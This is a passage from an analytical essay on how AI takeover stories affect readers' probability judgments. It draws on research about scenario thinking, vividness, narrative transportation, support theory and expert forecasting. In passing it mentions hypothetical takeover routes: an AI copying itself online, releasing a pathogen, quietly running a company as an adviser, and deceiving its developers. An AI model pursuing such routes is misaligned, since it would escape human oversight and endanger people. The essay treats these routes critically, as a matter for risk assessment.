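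Kahneman and Tversky studied how people imagine undoing a past event. Students read about Mr. Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction, and completed his family's thought, "If only...". In one version, he had left work at his usual time but driven home by an unusual route. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. Thirty-three answers changed the route in the first version, compared with eight in the second. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. They concluded that people prefer "downhill" changes, which remove something surprising from a story, and rarely make "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely.

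On this view, a good scenario runs mostly downhill from the present to the outcome, with no large uphill step. Based only on informal observation, they reported that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has. The example below compares the eight-step story from earlier with a short story that has one doubtful step.

| Story | Weakest link | Probability of the whole story |
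|---|---|---|
| Eight steps at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Two steps at 0.9 and one at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

A reader who judges a story by its least plausible step will find the first story much more believable, though it is less probable. An author can add any number of fairly likely steps without weakening this reader's belief, but one absurd step will weaken it greatly.

Kahneman and Tversky also claimed that when people can't see how the present could lead to some event, describing the intermediate stages raises the probability they give to the event itself. AI takeover seems to be such an event, since many people find it hard to see how software could overpower humans, who control the power supply.

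They also predicted that people who judge by scenarios would favor dramatic turning points and underestimate outcomes that arrive by slow, incremental change, though they said research was lacking on both points. If they are right, the gradual loss of control in the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* will seem less likely than a war or an engineered plague, whatever the real odds are.

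Kahneman and Tversky also predicted that people would judge events with one plausible scenario too likely relative to events that could happen in many unlikely ways. They were thinking of plans, where every step looks as if it should work and the planner overlooks the many small failures that could each ruin the plan. Most takeover stories describe an AI's plan, so readers may be too confident that it would succeed. But if a real takeover would most likely happen in one of many ways that each look improbable, the same bias would make people underestimate the chance of takeover as a whole. Without measurements, nobody can say which error is larger.

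### Asking people to imagine

The simplest way to test these ideas is to have people imagine an event and then rate how likely it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match, but predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

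Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people build causal connections as they explain. Carroll asked some of the students to explain the imagined result as well. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it, so imagining the result was apparently enough to make it seem more likely.

The election experiment compared two groups who imagined opposite results. Their answers differed afterward, but the experiment doesn't show how far either group had moved from what it would have said without imagining anything. It also shows no special pull towards disaster, since imagining either man's victory favored that man. The football result suggests that imagining an event may not change every related belief. A reader might finish a takeover story more worried about takeover and still give the same answer as before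 to a closely related question, such as when AI will automate most office work.

*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a chapter reprinting research from 1985) describes a similar experiment from 1982. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and the people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when it was offered. The cable result is more impressive because it involved a real purchase, but it is weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Picturing an evening of television may have shown homeowners that they would like it, and whether they subscribed was up to them.

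Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this type and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler proposed that they temporarily assume it is true to do the task, then check how well it would account for the evidence. While it lasts, this assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, which puts other possibilities at a disadvantage.

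If that is right, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should have the same effect. Reading fiction is a likely example, because it is hard to follow Sable's story while refusing to accept that Sable exists. However, Koehler's review covered people who did the explaining or imagining themselves, and a reader who is given every scene does less of both.

One possible remedy is to imagine other outcomes with equal care. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997) reported in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood* that how probable people judged a causal scenario to be depended on whether they had generated one scenario, several or many. *AI 2027* partly applies this remedy by offering two endings, but both follow from a company automating its own research in 2027. A reader who finishes both has pictured two very different results of rapid AI progress, but not progress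 slowing down for ordinary reasons such as cost.

Imagining an event may not be necessary to make it seem more likely. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) studied conditional predictions, such as how likely oil is to pass $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying it. They proposed that people overestimate the probability of a stated outcome given a stated condition, even when nobody has asked them to imagine or explain it. If so, people who carefully assign a probability to each step of a takeover story would still tend to overestimate, because each probability is a conditional prediction whose outcome the author has already supplied. Suppose the right figure for each of eight steps is 0.7 and the reader estimates 0.8 for each. These small errors would make the reader's figure for the whole story 0.17 instead of 0.06, nearly three times the right figure.

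### When the event is hard to picture

If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, then trying and failing to picture it should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this with an unfamiliar disease. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, people who imagined having them rated their own chance of catching the disease higher than did people who only read the description. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, people who tried to imagine them rated their chance lower than did those who only read about them.

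*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar effect in mock jurors. They read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched the evidence and who claimed the match was a coincidence. The jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Here too, the imagined examples were only people who might exist, not additional suspects with evidence against them.

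These results imply that a takeover story can lower belief in a takeover. A reader may follow the story until a step they can't picture, such as an AI designing a pathogen or building an industry that needs no people, and conclude that a takeover is less likely than they had thought. The weakest-link observation also supports this. One question the Lawfare review found open is whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and that is the part of the story where readers have the least experience to draw on.

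This helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable's expansion slow and comprehensible. They might have persuaded fewer people by describing methods that no reader could follow, even if they believed a real superintelligence would use such methods. But the version that is easiest to imagine may be a poor guide to what they expect.

A step in a takeover story can be hard to imagine without being flawed. A weak chess player can't picture how a grandmaster will beat them but should still expect to lose. The comparison works only if the AI is that much better than people at the skills a takeover requires, which is disputed. A specific reason to think a step would fail, such as the time it takes to build factories, is stronger grounds for doubt than being unable to imagine it.

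### Vividness and information

Complaints about vivid stories often confuse the effect of vividness with the effect of new information. Most researchers follow Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in calling information vivid when it is emotionally interesting, concrete, rich in imagery or close to the reader. A vivid passage can also tell the reader something new. If a scene about a robot factory teaches someone how quickly car plants have switched to making weapons, they can reasonably change their mind. The charge of inflation is that vividness persuades people more than the information warrants. Testing it requires comparing a vivid message with a plain one that contains the same information.

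Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed such tests in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often made no difference to attitudes, and noted that it sometimes made them more favorable and sometimes less.

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions to act by 0.39 more. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means that a random reader of the vivid message would be more persuaded than a random reader of the plain one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Without the experiments that had extreme results, the differences fell to 0.17 for attitudes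 and 0.22 for intentions.

The smaller figures are probably closer to the truth. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving averages, which mainly excludes disappointing results. They also saw signs that small experiments with weak effects had gone unpublished. A statistical test for this bias fell just short of significance, and they judged the bias unlikely, but that judgment seems too generous given how lopsided their plots were.

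They also found that vividness had a larger effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message, which fits the idea that vivid material works by coming to mind easily. Personal testimony influenced intentions more than concrete wording did. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive than when it was negative, so the average effect may overstate how much vividness helps a story about human extinction persuade people. Most participants were American students reading about health or consumer products, and the analysis covered attitudes and intentions but not probability estimates.

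Blondé and Girandola also describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more than the plain ones did. Critics of takeover stories could be making the same mistake when they assume that a gripping story must be changing other readers' minds.

### Stories in order and readers absorbed

A takeover story differs from a vivid sentence because its parts are connected. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie tested the effect of this connection in mock trials. They varied only the order of the evidence, presenting it either in the order of the events it described or witness by witness. People tended to favor the side whose evidence came in story order, so the difference came from how easily they could assemble the facts into a sequence of motives, acts and results.

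A court has some reason to trust a coherent account, because the lawyers did not choose the evidence freely and a false account usually has trouble fitting all of it. An author writing about 2030, however, can change any motive or event that doesn't fit.

Readers can also become absorbed in a story, which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called transportation. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define it as a state in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the story's events. In the questionnaire Green and Brock devised in 2000, people rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. Researchers think transportation makes stories persuasive partly because absorbed readers are less resistant to what the story implies.

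Absorbed readers remain partly aware of the real world. Green and Appel describe research in which attention rose at the suspenseful moments of a film, and other work in which the most transported people also thought more about themselves and about reality. When a story contradicts a reader's own experience, the reader may become critical and stop being absorbed. A computer security specialist could easily react this way to a story about an AI copying itself onto the internet, while a reader who knows nothing about the subject stays absorbed.

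*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) examines 17 meta-analyses of how stories persuade people. Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with the story and 0.19 with attitudes that did. Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* combined 25 health studies with 9,330 participants and found a much smaller correlation of 0.063. The table puts these results on the same scale as the vividness results, assuming normal distributions and groups of equal size.

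| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Effect | Chance that the first person is more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid message against plain, attitudes | Blondé and Girandola | 0.31 SD | 59% |
| The same without extreme results | Blondé and Girandola | 0.17 SD | 55% |
| Story against comparison group, beliefs | Braddock and Dillard | r = 0.17 | 60% |
| Story against comparison group, attitudes | Braddock and Dillard | r = 0.19 | 61% |
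| Health story against comparison group | Shen and colleagues | r = 0.063 | 54% |

These are averages over many stories, and an exceptionally good or bad story could have a much larger or smaller effect. But they are evidence against the idea that stories routinely overwhelm readers' judgment. Studies comparing stories directly with non-narrative messages have found stories more effective at changing attitudes and intentions, but not at changing beliefs, which are closer to the estimates at issue here.

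Shen and colleagues found that audio and video health stories had a significant effect and printed ones did not, whereas Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media. If the health result also held for stories about AI takeover, AI in Context's 40-minute film of Sable's story would persuade more people than the chapters it came from. Braddock and Dillard's finding is a reason not to count on that.

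### Stories about the reader's own life

Most takeover stories are about other people, such as a company's staff or a president's advisers. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stories about the reader. Participants describe their circumstances to a system, which uses a language model to write the opening of a story in which an event disrupts their lives. They then continue the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

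The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused in the story by cuts to training grants. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, one comparison group read a fixed story, or vignette, on the same general subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured which policies people supported and how close the risk felt, for example by asking whether they could imagine its effects on their own lives. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

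| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | Fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed far more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in people's views on science funding. This explanation remains a guess because they did not vary how settled people's opinions were, but another result fits it. In the science experiment, the personal story shifted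 the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations more than the fixed story did, and had almost no effect on the rest.

On that pattern, a takeover story should affect people who have never thought about AI takeover more than people who have argued about it for years. That would be a problem if the newcomers are least able to spot a weak step in the story. It could also be an improvement if they previously had no idea how a takeover could happen.

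The researchers also pooled both experiments to estimate how much of the personal story's advantage over the fixed story in changing attitudes came through closeness and how much through transportation. Together these accounted for 59% of the effect. The estimated effect was 0.15 through closeness alone, 0.05 through closeness and then transportation, and 0.00 through transportation alone. Being absorbed in the story seems to have mattered only to the extent that the subject already felt relevant to the participant's life. However, the researchers measured closeness, transportation and attitudes at the same sitting and did not assign closeness at random, so people may have reported feeling closer to the issue because they already supported the policy.

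Many people in the satellite experiment said that writing about an ordinary evening had shown them how much of it depended on satellites, including card payments. Someone who learns this has a good reason to care more about satellite security. The experiments can't separate the effect of learning this from the effect of the imagery. In the science experiment, even the fixed story had different content, since it described a girl whose cancer responded to a new therapy.

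Details helped some participants and put off others. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in what people said had worked and in what they said had not. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility (29 of 78 substantive criticisms), and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed more in this experiment than in the other. A story can apparently change a group's attitudes overall even if some readers find it far-fetched, which counts against a simple version of the weakest-link idea.

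Neither experiment was about AI takeover, and the researchers didn't ask participants in either one how likely the event was. Someone can support spending more on satellite security because they have realized how bad an attack would be, without thinking an attack any more likely. The researchers also took their measurements right after the writing task, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

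Some participants became so interested in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. One said that as the story developed, they had thought more about science funding in their own life than about science funding overall. Readers of a takeover story could similarly remember much more clearly the scene in which the pathogen spreads than the reasons to think an AI would want to release it.

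## What scenarios do to professional forecasts

Professional planners often write scenarios to make people less sure of themselves. A consultant might have an oil company imagine several very different ways a decade could go and work out what could lead to each. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) contrasts this approach with forecasting, which treats the future as a set of separate events and gives each a probability. The futurist Herman Kahn said that scenarios provide "ersatz experience" of unprecedented situations, and a takeover story does the same. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts forecast better after a scenario exercise.

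### Canada and Japan

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On a typical question, the experts assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. The main result, as Collins summarizes it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, was that the experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance.

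How the experts thought mattered more than their years of experience. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who piece together many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more readily. When an outcome surprised them, they moved their opinions 59% as far as probability theory required, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19%.

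Imagining other futures ought to make "hedgehogs", experts who rely on one big idea, think more like "foxes", who draw on many. Tetlock tested this by asking experts about the future of Canada, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, and about the future of the Japanese economy. For Canada, the experts first answered a simple question about whether the country would break up. They then gave probabilities for many narrower futures, which combined separatist wins or losses in elections, the referendum result, economic downturns and the level of acrimony.

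On the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. On the narrower futures, the total averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2006), reports that every outcome seemed more likely after the exercise, including outcomes that never happened. Tetlock thought that each branch brought vivid images and a plausible plot, so that "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

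LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same title, reports that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It was also larger for more detailed scenarios, and larger for specialists than for professionals from other fields. A takeover story describes drastic change in detail, so the effect may be larger for an open-minded AI specialist than for a stubborn outsider.

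When an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100%, a planner can divide each one by the total, but that doesn't restore the expert's original judgment. Suppose an expert starts by giving the break-up of Canada a probability of 20% and its survival 80%. After the scenario exercise, the break-up scenarios add up to 70% and the survival scenarios to 88%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives a break-up 44% and survival 56%. The probability of a break-up has more than doubled, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

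Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. When Tetlock showed participants that their totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had produced during the exercise. Collins reports that the foxes' shift lowered their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

The impossible totals are strong evidence that the exercise distorted people's judgment, because they would be wrong whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it comes from a small number of questions and depends on Canada having stayed together. If Tetlock had run the same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988, a higher probability of break-up would have made the forecasts more accurate.

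### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation for totals like these. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the support:

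P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Their central inequality is about unpacking, which means listing the specific ways an event could happen. If A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, and they can't both occur, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People give a general description no more support than they give its listed parts combined, and usually less. Listing the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and draws their attention to each one. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%.

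The same arithmetic applies to AI takeover. Suppose a forecaster gives "AI takeover" 1 unit of support and "no AI takeover" 4. Unpacking takeover into a gradual loss of control (0.8), a sudden seizure of power (0.7) and any other route (0.5) raises its support to 2. Unpacking the alternative into stalled AI progress (2), people keeping control of very capable AI (4) and anything else (2) raises its support to 8.

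| What the forecaster reads | Support for takeover | Support for no takeover | Judged probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| General descriptions of both | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Takeover unpacked | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| No takeover unpacked | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Both unpacked | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The forecaster's answer ranges from 11% to 33% on the same evidence. Someone who reads only takeover stories will tend to answer near the high end, and someone who reads only about ways AI could turn out fine, near the low end. Unpacking both sides returns the forecaster to 20% only because the example doubles the support for each. The theory describes how wording affects judgments but doesn't identify which wording leads to the right answer, so it doesn't show that 20% is correct.

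Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities add up to 1 when there are only two possibilities. The total exceeds 1 when there are three or more and people judge each in turn, because they lump the rest together as "anything else". If three outcomes have 1 unit of support each, but any two lumped together get only 1.5 units instead of 2, then each outcome has a judged probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the three add up to 120%. Tetlock's experts had many more than three futures to judge.

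The excess also grows when the evidence fits several possibilities. A report that an AI system deceived its developers fits nearly every takeover story. Someone who judges the stories one at a time could count that report in favor of each, and end up with a total probability of takeover higher than the report justifies.

### What people overlook when nobody lists it

Support theory also predicts that people will underrate possibilities that a general description covers but doesn't name. The best-known demonstration predates the theory. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The tree in their study showed reasons a car might fail to start. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, including one for "all other problems".

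People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and about 39 to the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have assigned about 47 failures to "all other problems". They assigned only 14 and put the other 33 in the remaining branches. Experienced mechanics also adjusted too little for missing branches.

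Some of this was reasonable. A person who sees a professional-looking diagram may assume it includes the main causes. They may also think a broken starter motor belongs under a branch they can see, such as the battery. But most decisions about real dangers also begin with someone else's list, and its readers have the same reasons to trust it.

The best experimental evidence for the defenders of takeover stories is that people underestimate the probability of "all other problems". Someone who has never read about AI takeover has no separate category for it, so they count it, if at all, under "all other problems". A story gives the danger its own category. If the person's probability of takeover rises afterward, the story may have corrected an error.

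The comparison is limited because Fischhoff and his colleagues left out well-known causes of car failure and could check the answers against the full tree. Nobody has the full tree for the next century of AI, and a danger that nobody has listed may deserve a probability close to zero. A single story also doesn't fill in the rest of the tree. Someone who learns from Clymer's story to worry about engineered pathogens may still overlook the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes. Ordinary outcomes can be missing too. Someone who has read ten takeover stories has ten branches for takeover and perhaps only one for everything else.

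Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to some or all of the tree's branches had small effects. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that more detail made the inflation worse. One likely reason is that the car estimates had to add up to 100, so a branch could gain only what others lost, and detail added everywhere would mostly cancel out. Tetlock's experts had no such limit until the end. Splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, as support theory later predicted. An author who presents the theft of an AI model and the sabotage of its safety tests as separate dangers may make them seem more serious than one who groups both under "security failures".

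### The dispute over climate scenarios

Planners have argued for decades over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The argument became especially sharp over climate change, because projections of warming depend on how much carbon dioxide people will emit over the coming century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used scenarios built around storylines about population, economic growth and technology. Their developers declined to say how probable each scenario was.

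In 2008 the engineers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident. The more detail a storyline has, they wrote, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder it becomes to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Readers then underestimate the range of possible futures. This is compatible with the inflation that Tetlock found, because someone who has read four detailed storylines may overestimate the probability of all four and still neglect the futures outside them.

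Energy forecasters have often been overconfident. Morgan's research center, the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, collected examples in *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background paper for a workshop that year. It describes forecasts of American energy use in 2000 that various groups made between 1960 and 1980. Even those with fairly wide ranges missed the true figure. Morgan adds in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that official American projections of when China would overtake the United States in energy use kept getting earlier, and that China did so sooner still.

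People are also overconfident about facts they could look up. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making reviews laboratory studies in which participants gave ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges between 5% and 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

None of these participants had read a storyline, and many of the failed energy forecasts were plain projections of a single number. The examples show that overconfidence is widespread, but they can't show that storylines cause it or make it worse. For that claim, Morgan and Keith relied mainly on psychological research like that described in earlier sections. The workshop's organizers asked the participants whether these concerns were "overblown".

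*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) lists the objections that scenario builders have made to probabilities for about 35 years. They say that scenarios are for exploring possible and preferred futures, and that a probability makes a plausible story look like a prediction, implies too much precision and distracts from the storytelling. They also say that planners who treat all the scenarios as equally likely will prepare for each one, including unlikely ones that would matter a great deal.

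It can be sensible to prepare for an unlikely scenario, as when a city prepares for a flood it doesn't expect. But to decide how to divide money between flood walls and hospitals, the city needs at least a rough idea of how likely the flood is. Treating scenarios as equally likely also implicitly assigns them probabilities. If four scenarios covered every possible future, each would have a probability of 25%, and adding a fifth would cut each to 20%, however far-fetched the fifth was.

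Others object to the emphasis on probability more generally. Robinson, an expert reviewer of a US government report on climate scenarios, suspected that the report favored probabilities because its authors ranked some kinds of knowledge above others. They replied that they were ranking only how confident people can be about cause and effect. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) criticizes treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice and argues for a wider set of methods.

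Each IPCC scenario is essentially a single line through time that gives exact values for emissions, population and other quantities. On a continuous scale, the probability of following one exact line is zero. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, this is the only strictly correct argument against assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but the scenario developers never used it. A region around the line can have a probability, so it makes sense to ask how likely emissions in 2100 are to fall between two given values.

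The same argument justifies omitting a probability for one exact takeover story, but not for AI takeover in general.

Readers have also supplied their own probabilities when scenarios left them out. The most extreme of the IPCC's later scenarios, RCP 8.5, describes unchecked burning of fossil fuels and nearly 5°C of warming. *The Debate over the United Nations' Energy Emissions Projections*, an article in Eos, notes that people sometimes call it the business-as-usual scenario, which makes it sound like the most likely future. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and in one comparison, the IPCC's scenarios had overshot actual energy emissions over the previous 15 years.

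Burgess and colleagues (2020) warn that scenarios can mislead when they don't match real trends. Pielke (2025), in *The Future is Already Here Somewhere*, blames misreadings on complexity, since even experts must work hard to find out what a climate scenario assumes. An overshoot of 15 years doesn't prove that a storyline biased anybody, because a scenario can start from bad economic assumptions. But the business-as-usual label is a warning for writers who call their takeover story only an illustration. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making observes that many users quickly drop a projection's cautions and treat it as a prediction.

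### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to judge how likely the general outcome is before reading or writing any scenarios. Tetlock's experts did this when they answered the plain question about Canada. Their later figures still added up to 1.58, but the earlier answers made the problem visible. A reader who writes down 10% for AI takeover, then reads five stories and finds that their separate probabilities add up to 30%, knows that at least one of the figures is wrong. The stories may have reminded them of routes they had forgotten, in which case 10% was too low, or may have led them to overestimate the risk. The foxes mostly trusted their new figures, and their forecasts got worse.

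Forcing the probabilities to add up to 1, as Tetlock's exercise did at the end, removes the contradiction but may leave the bias. It reduces every probability by the same proportion, so the outcome that the storytelling inflated most keeps much of its advantage, as in the example where a break-up went from 20% to 44%.

Writing a counter-scenario has better support. The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) ran three experiments in which participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, then judged how likely various outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome made people judge it more likely. Explaining a second one reduced this effect, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to consider further possibilities. The second outcome had to be plausible, though, so following a takeover story with one in which every government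 bans computers will probably help little.

Support theory suggests how these results could be consistent with Tetlock's, whose experts also imagined many alternatives but ended up worse off. Imagining an alternative lowers the probability people give the original outcome when the two must share the same 100%. When people judge each outcome separately, every story can raise the probability they give its own outcome without lowering any other. A reader who writes a counter-scenario should therefore describe both sides in similar detail and finish by dividing 100% among takeover and its alternatives.

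Using several scenarios helps with a different problem, overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in business strategy, reported in 1993 that working through multiple scenarios tended to widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. This is an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. In Schoemaker's view, scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a coherent story makes a neglected future seem more likely than it should, and this offsets people's excessive confidence in the future they already expected.

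That tradeoff makes sense for a company that has planned for only one oil price. It could also help someone estimating when AI will automate most programming, whose range of dates is probably too narrow. The method is less useful for estimating the probability of takeover, because it works by making each scenario more believable. Reading several takeover stories could widen a reader's view of how a takeover might happen, but also inflate their estimate of how likely it is. Unless some of the stories end without a takeover, the reader has unpacked only one of the two outcomes.

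Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities reduces the inflation somewhat but doesn't eliminate it. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by less when people estimated frequencies, such as the share of all deaths from a given cause, than when they judged the probability for a single case. Frequency questions also do little to help people notice missing possibilities, since the people who overlooked the ignition system were already estimating failures per 100. Someone who imagines 100 versions of this century will still draw on the kinds of future they have heard about.

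Some of Morgan and Keith's followers tried to improve the scenarios. Schweizer broke the IPCC storylines into parts and systematically checked whether the parts were consistent. Such a check can expose an impossible story, such as one in which a country's economy triples while its energy supply collapses. But the coherence of a story that passes may make it more convincing without making it more probable than the many other stories that would also pass.

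Morgan suggests that planners first ask what decision depends on the forecast and whether a different forecast would change it. If a government would fund the same security measures at AI companies whether takeover had a 2% or a 20% chance, an inflated estimate within that range doesn't harm the decision. If the decision would change, planners should ask whether anyone can make a precise enough forecast. If nobody can, Morgan recommends looking for options that work reasonably well across many futures, or that people can adopt in stages as they learn more. He also recommends simpler models for more distant dates, arguing that engineers shouldn't make a model more complex as they become less certain. A takeover story usually does the reverse, because its author has to keep inventing specific events long after the evidence for any of them has run out.

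## When a detailed story is good evidence

An invented story can still teach a reader something true. Few people can see at a glance whether 8,633 is prime, so someone might reasonably put the chance that it isn't at 70%. If a friend suggests that 89 divides it, they can check on paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and their estimate should rise to almost 100%. The friend's claim was more specific than the original question, but it pointed them to a possibility that was easy to check and that they would have been slow to find.

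A detailed takeover story can be good evidence for a reader who hasn't thought of every route. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, and in practice the AI runs the company. If a reader had assumed that an AI must escape before it can do harm, and they find this route workable, they have a good reason to raise their probability of takeover.

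On its own, a new route justifies raising the reader's estimate by no more than that route's probability. Suppose the reader began at 10% and gives the adviser route 2%. The new total is at most 12% if their 10% included none of that 2%, and at most 11% if it already included half of it under some vaguer heading. Someone who jumps from 10% to 30% needs a further reason. They might fairly argue that missing one route suggests they have missed others, but they have probably missed some obstacles too.

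Some stories should lower a reader's estimate of takeover risk. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), the Lawfare review mentioned earlier, points out that the obstacles Sable gets past are also places where people could add defences. Researchers could take it as a warning when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't interpret. AI companies could guard their models better, and laboratories their pathogens. A reader who hadn't realised how many chances people would have to stop Sable may reasonably finish the story less worried.

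### What the reminder excuses

Defenders of detailed stories can make the same point about the Poland study. Mentioning an invasion may have reminded one group of a likely cause, in which case its 0.47% could be right and the other group's 0.14% too low. If the other group hadn't considered Poland at all, the right figure for a break from any cause would be about 0.61%, the sum of the two.

Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so professional analysts answering in July 1982 almost certainly already knew of the danger. But people often fail to think of things they know, and a reminder can improve an estimate even if it adds no new facts.

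The reply excuses a difference between groups, but not one person who rates the story as more probable than its outcome, because that person has had the reminder when answering both questions. Nobody should think "89 divides 8,633" is more probable than "8,633 isn't prime", however little arithmetic they know.

### How surprising is a good story?

Most readers can't check a takeover story the way they can check a division problem. They know only that somebody has written one that seems coherent. How much this should raise their estimate of the danger depends on how much harder the story would have been to write if the danger were small.

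Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. For the claim that the danger is serious, it gives

P(serious given a good story) = P(serious) × P(good story given serious) / P(good story)

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the danger is serious. They think a search for a good story would succeed with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it is small. Reading a good story should then raise their 10% to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%. If the author is skilled enough to make almost anything coherent, so that the 0.6 becomes 0.85, the same calculation gives about 10.5%, barely above the starting 10%.

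| Chance of a good story if the danger is serious | Chance if the danger is small | Estimate after a good story | Estimate after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 10.5% | 6.9% |

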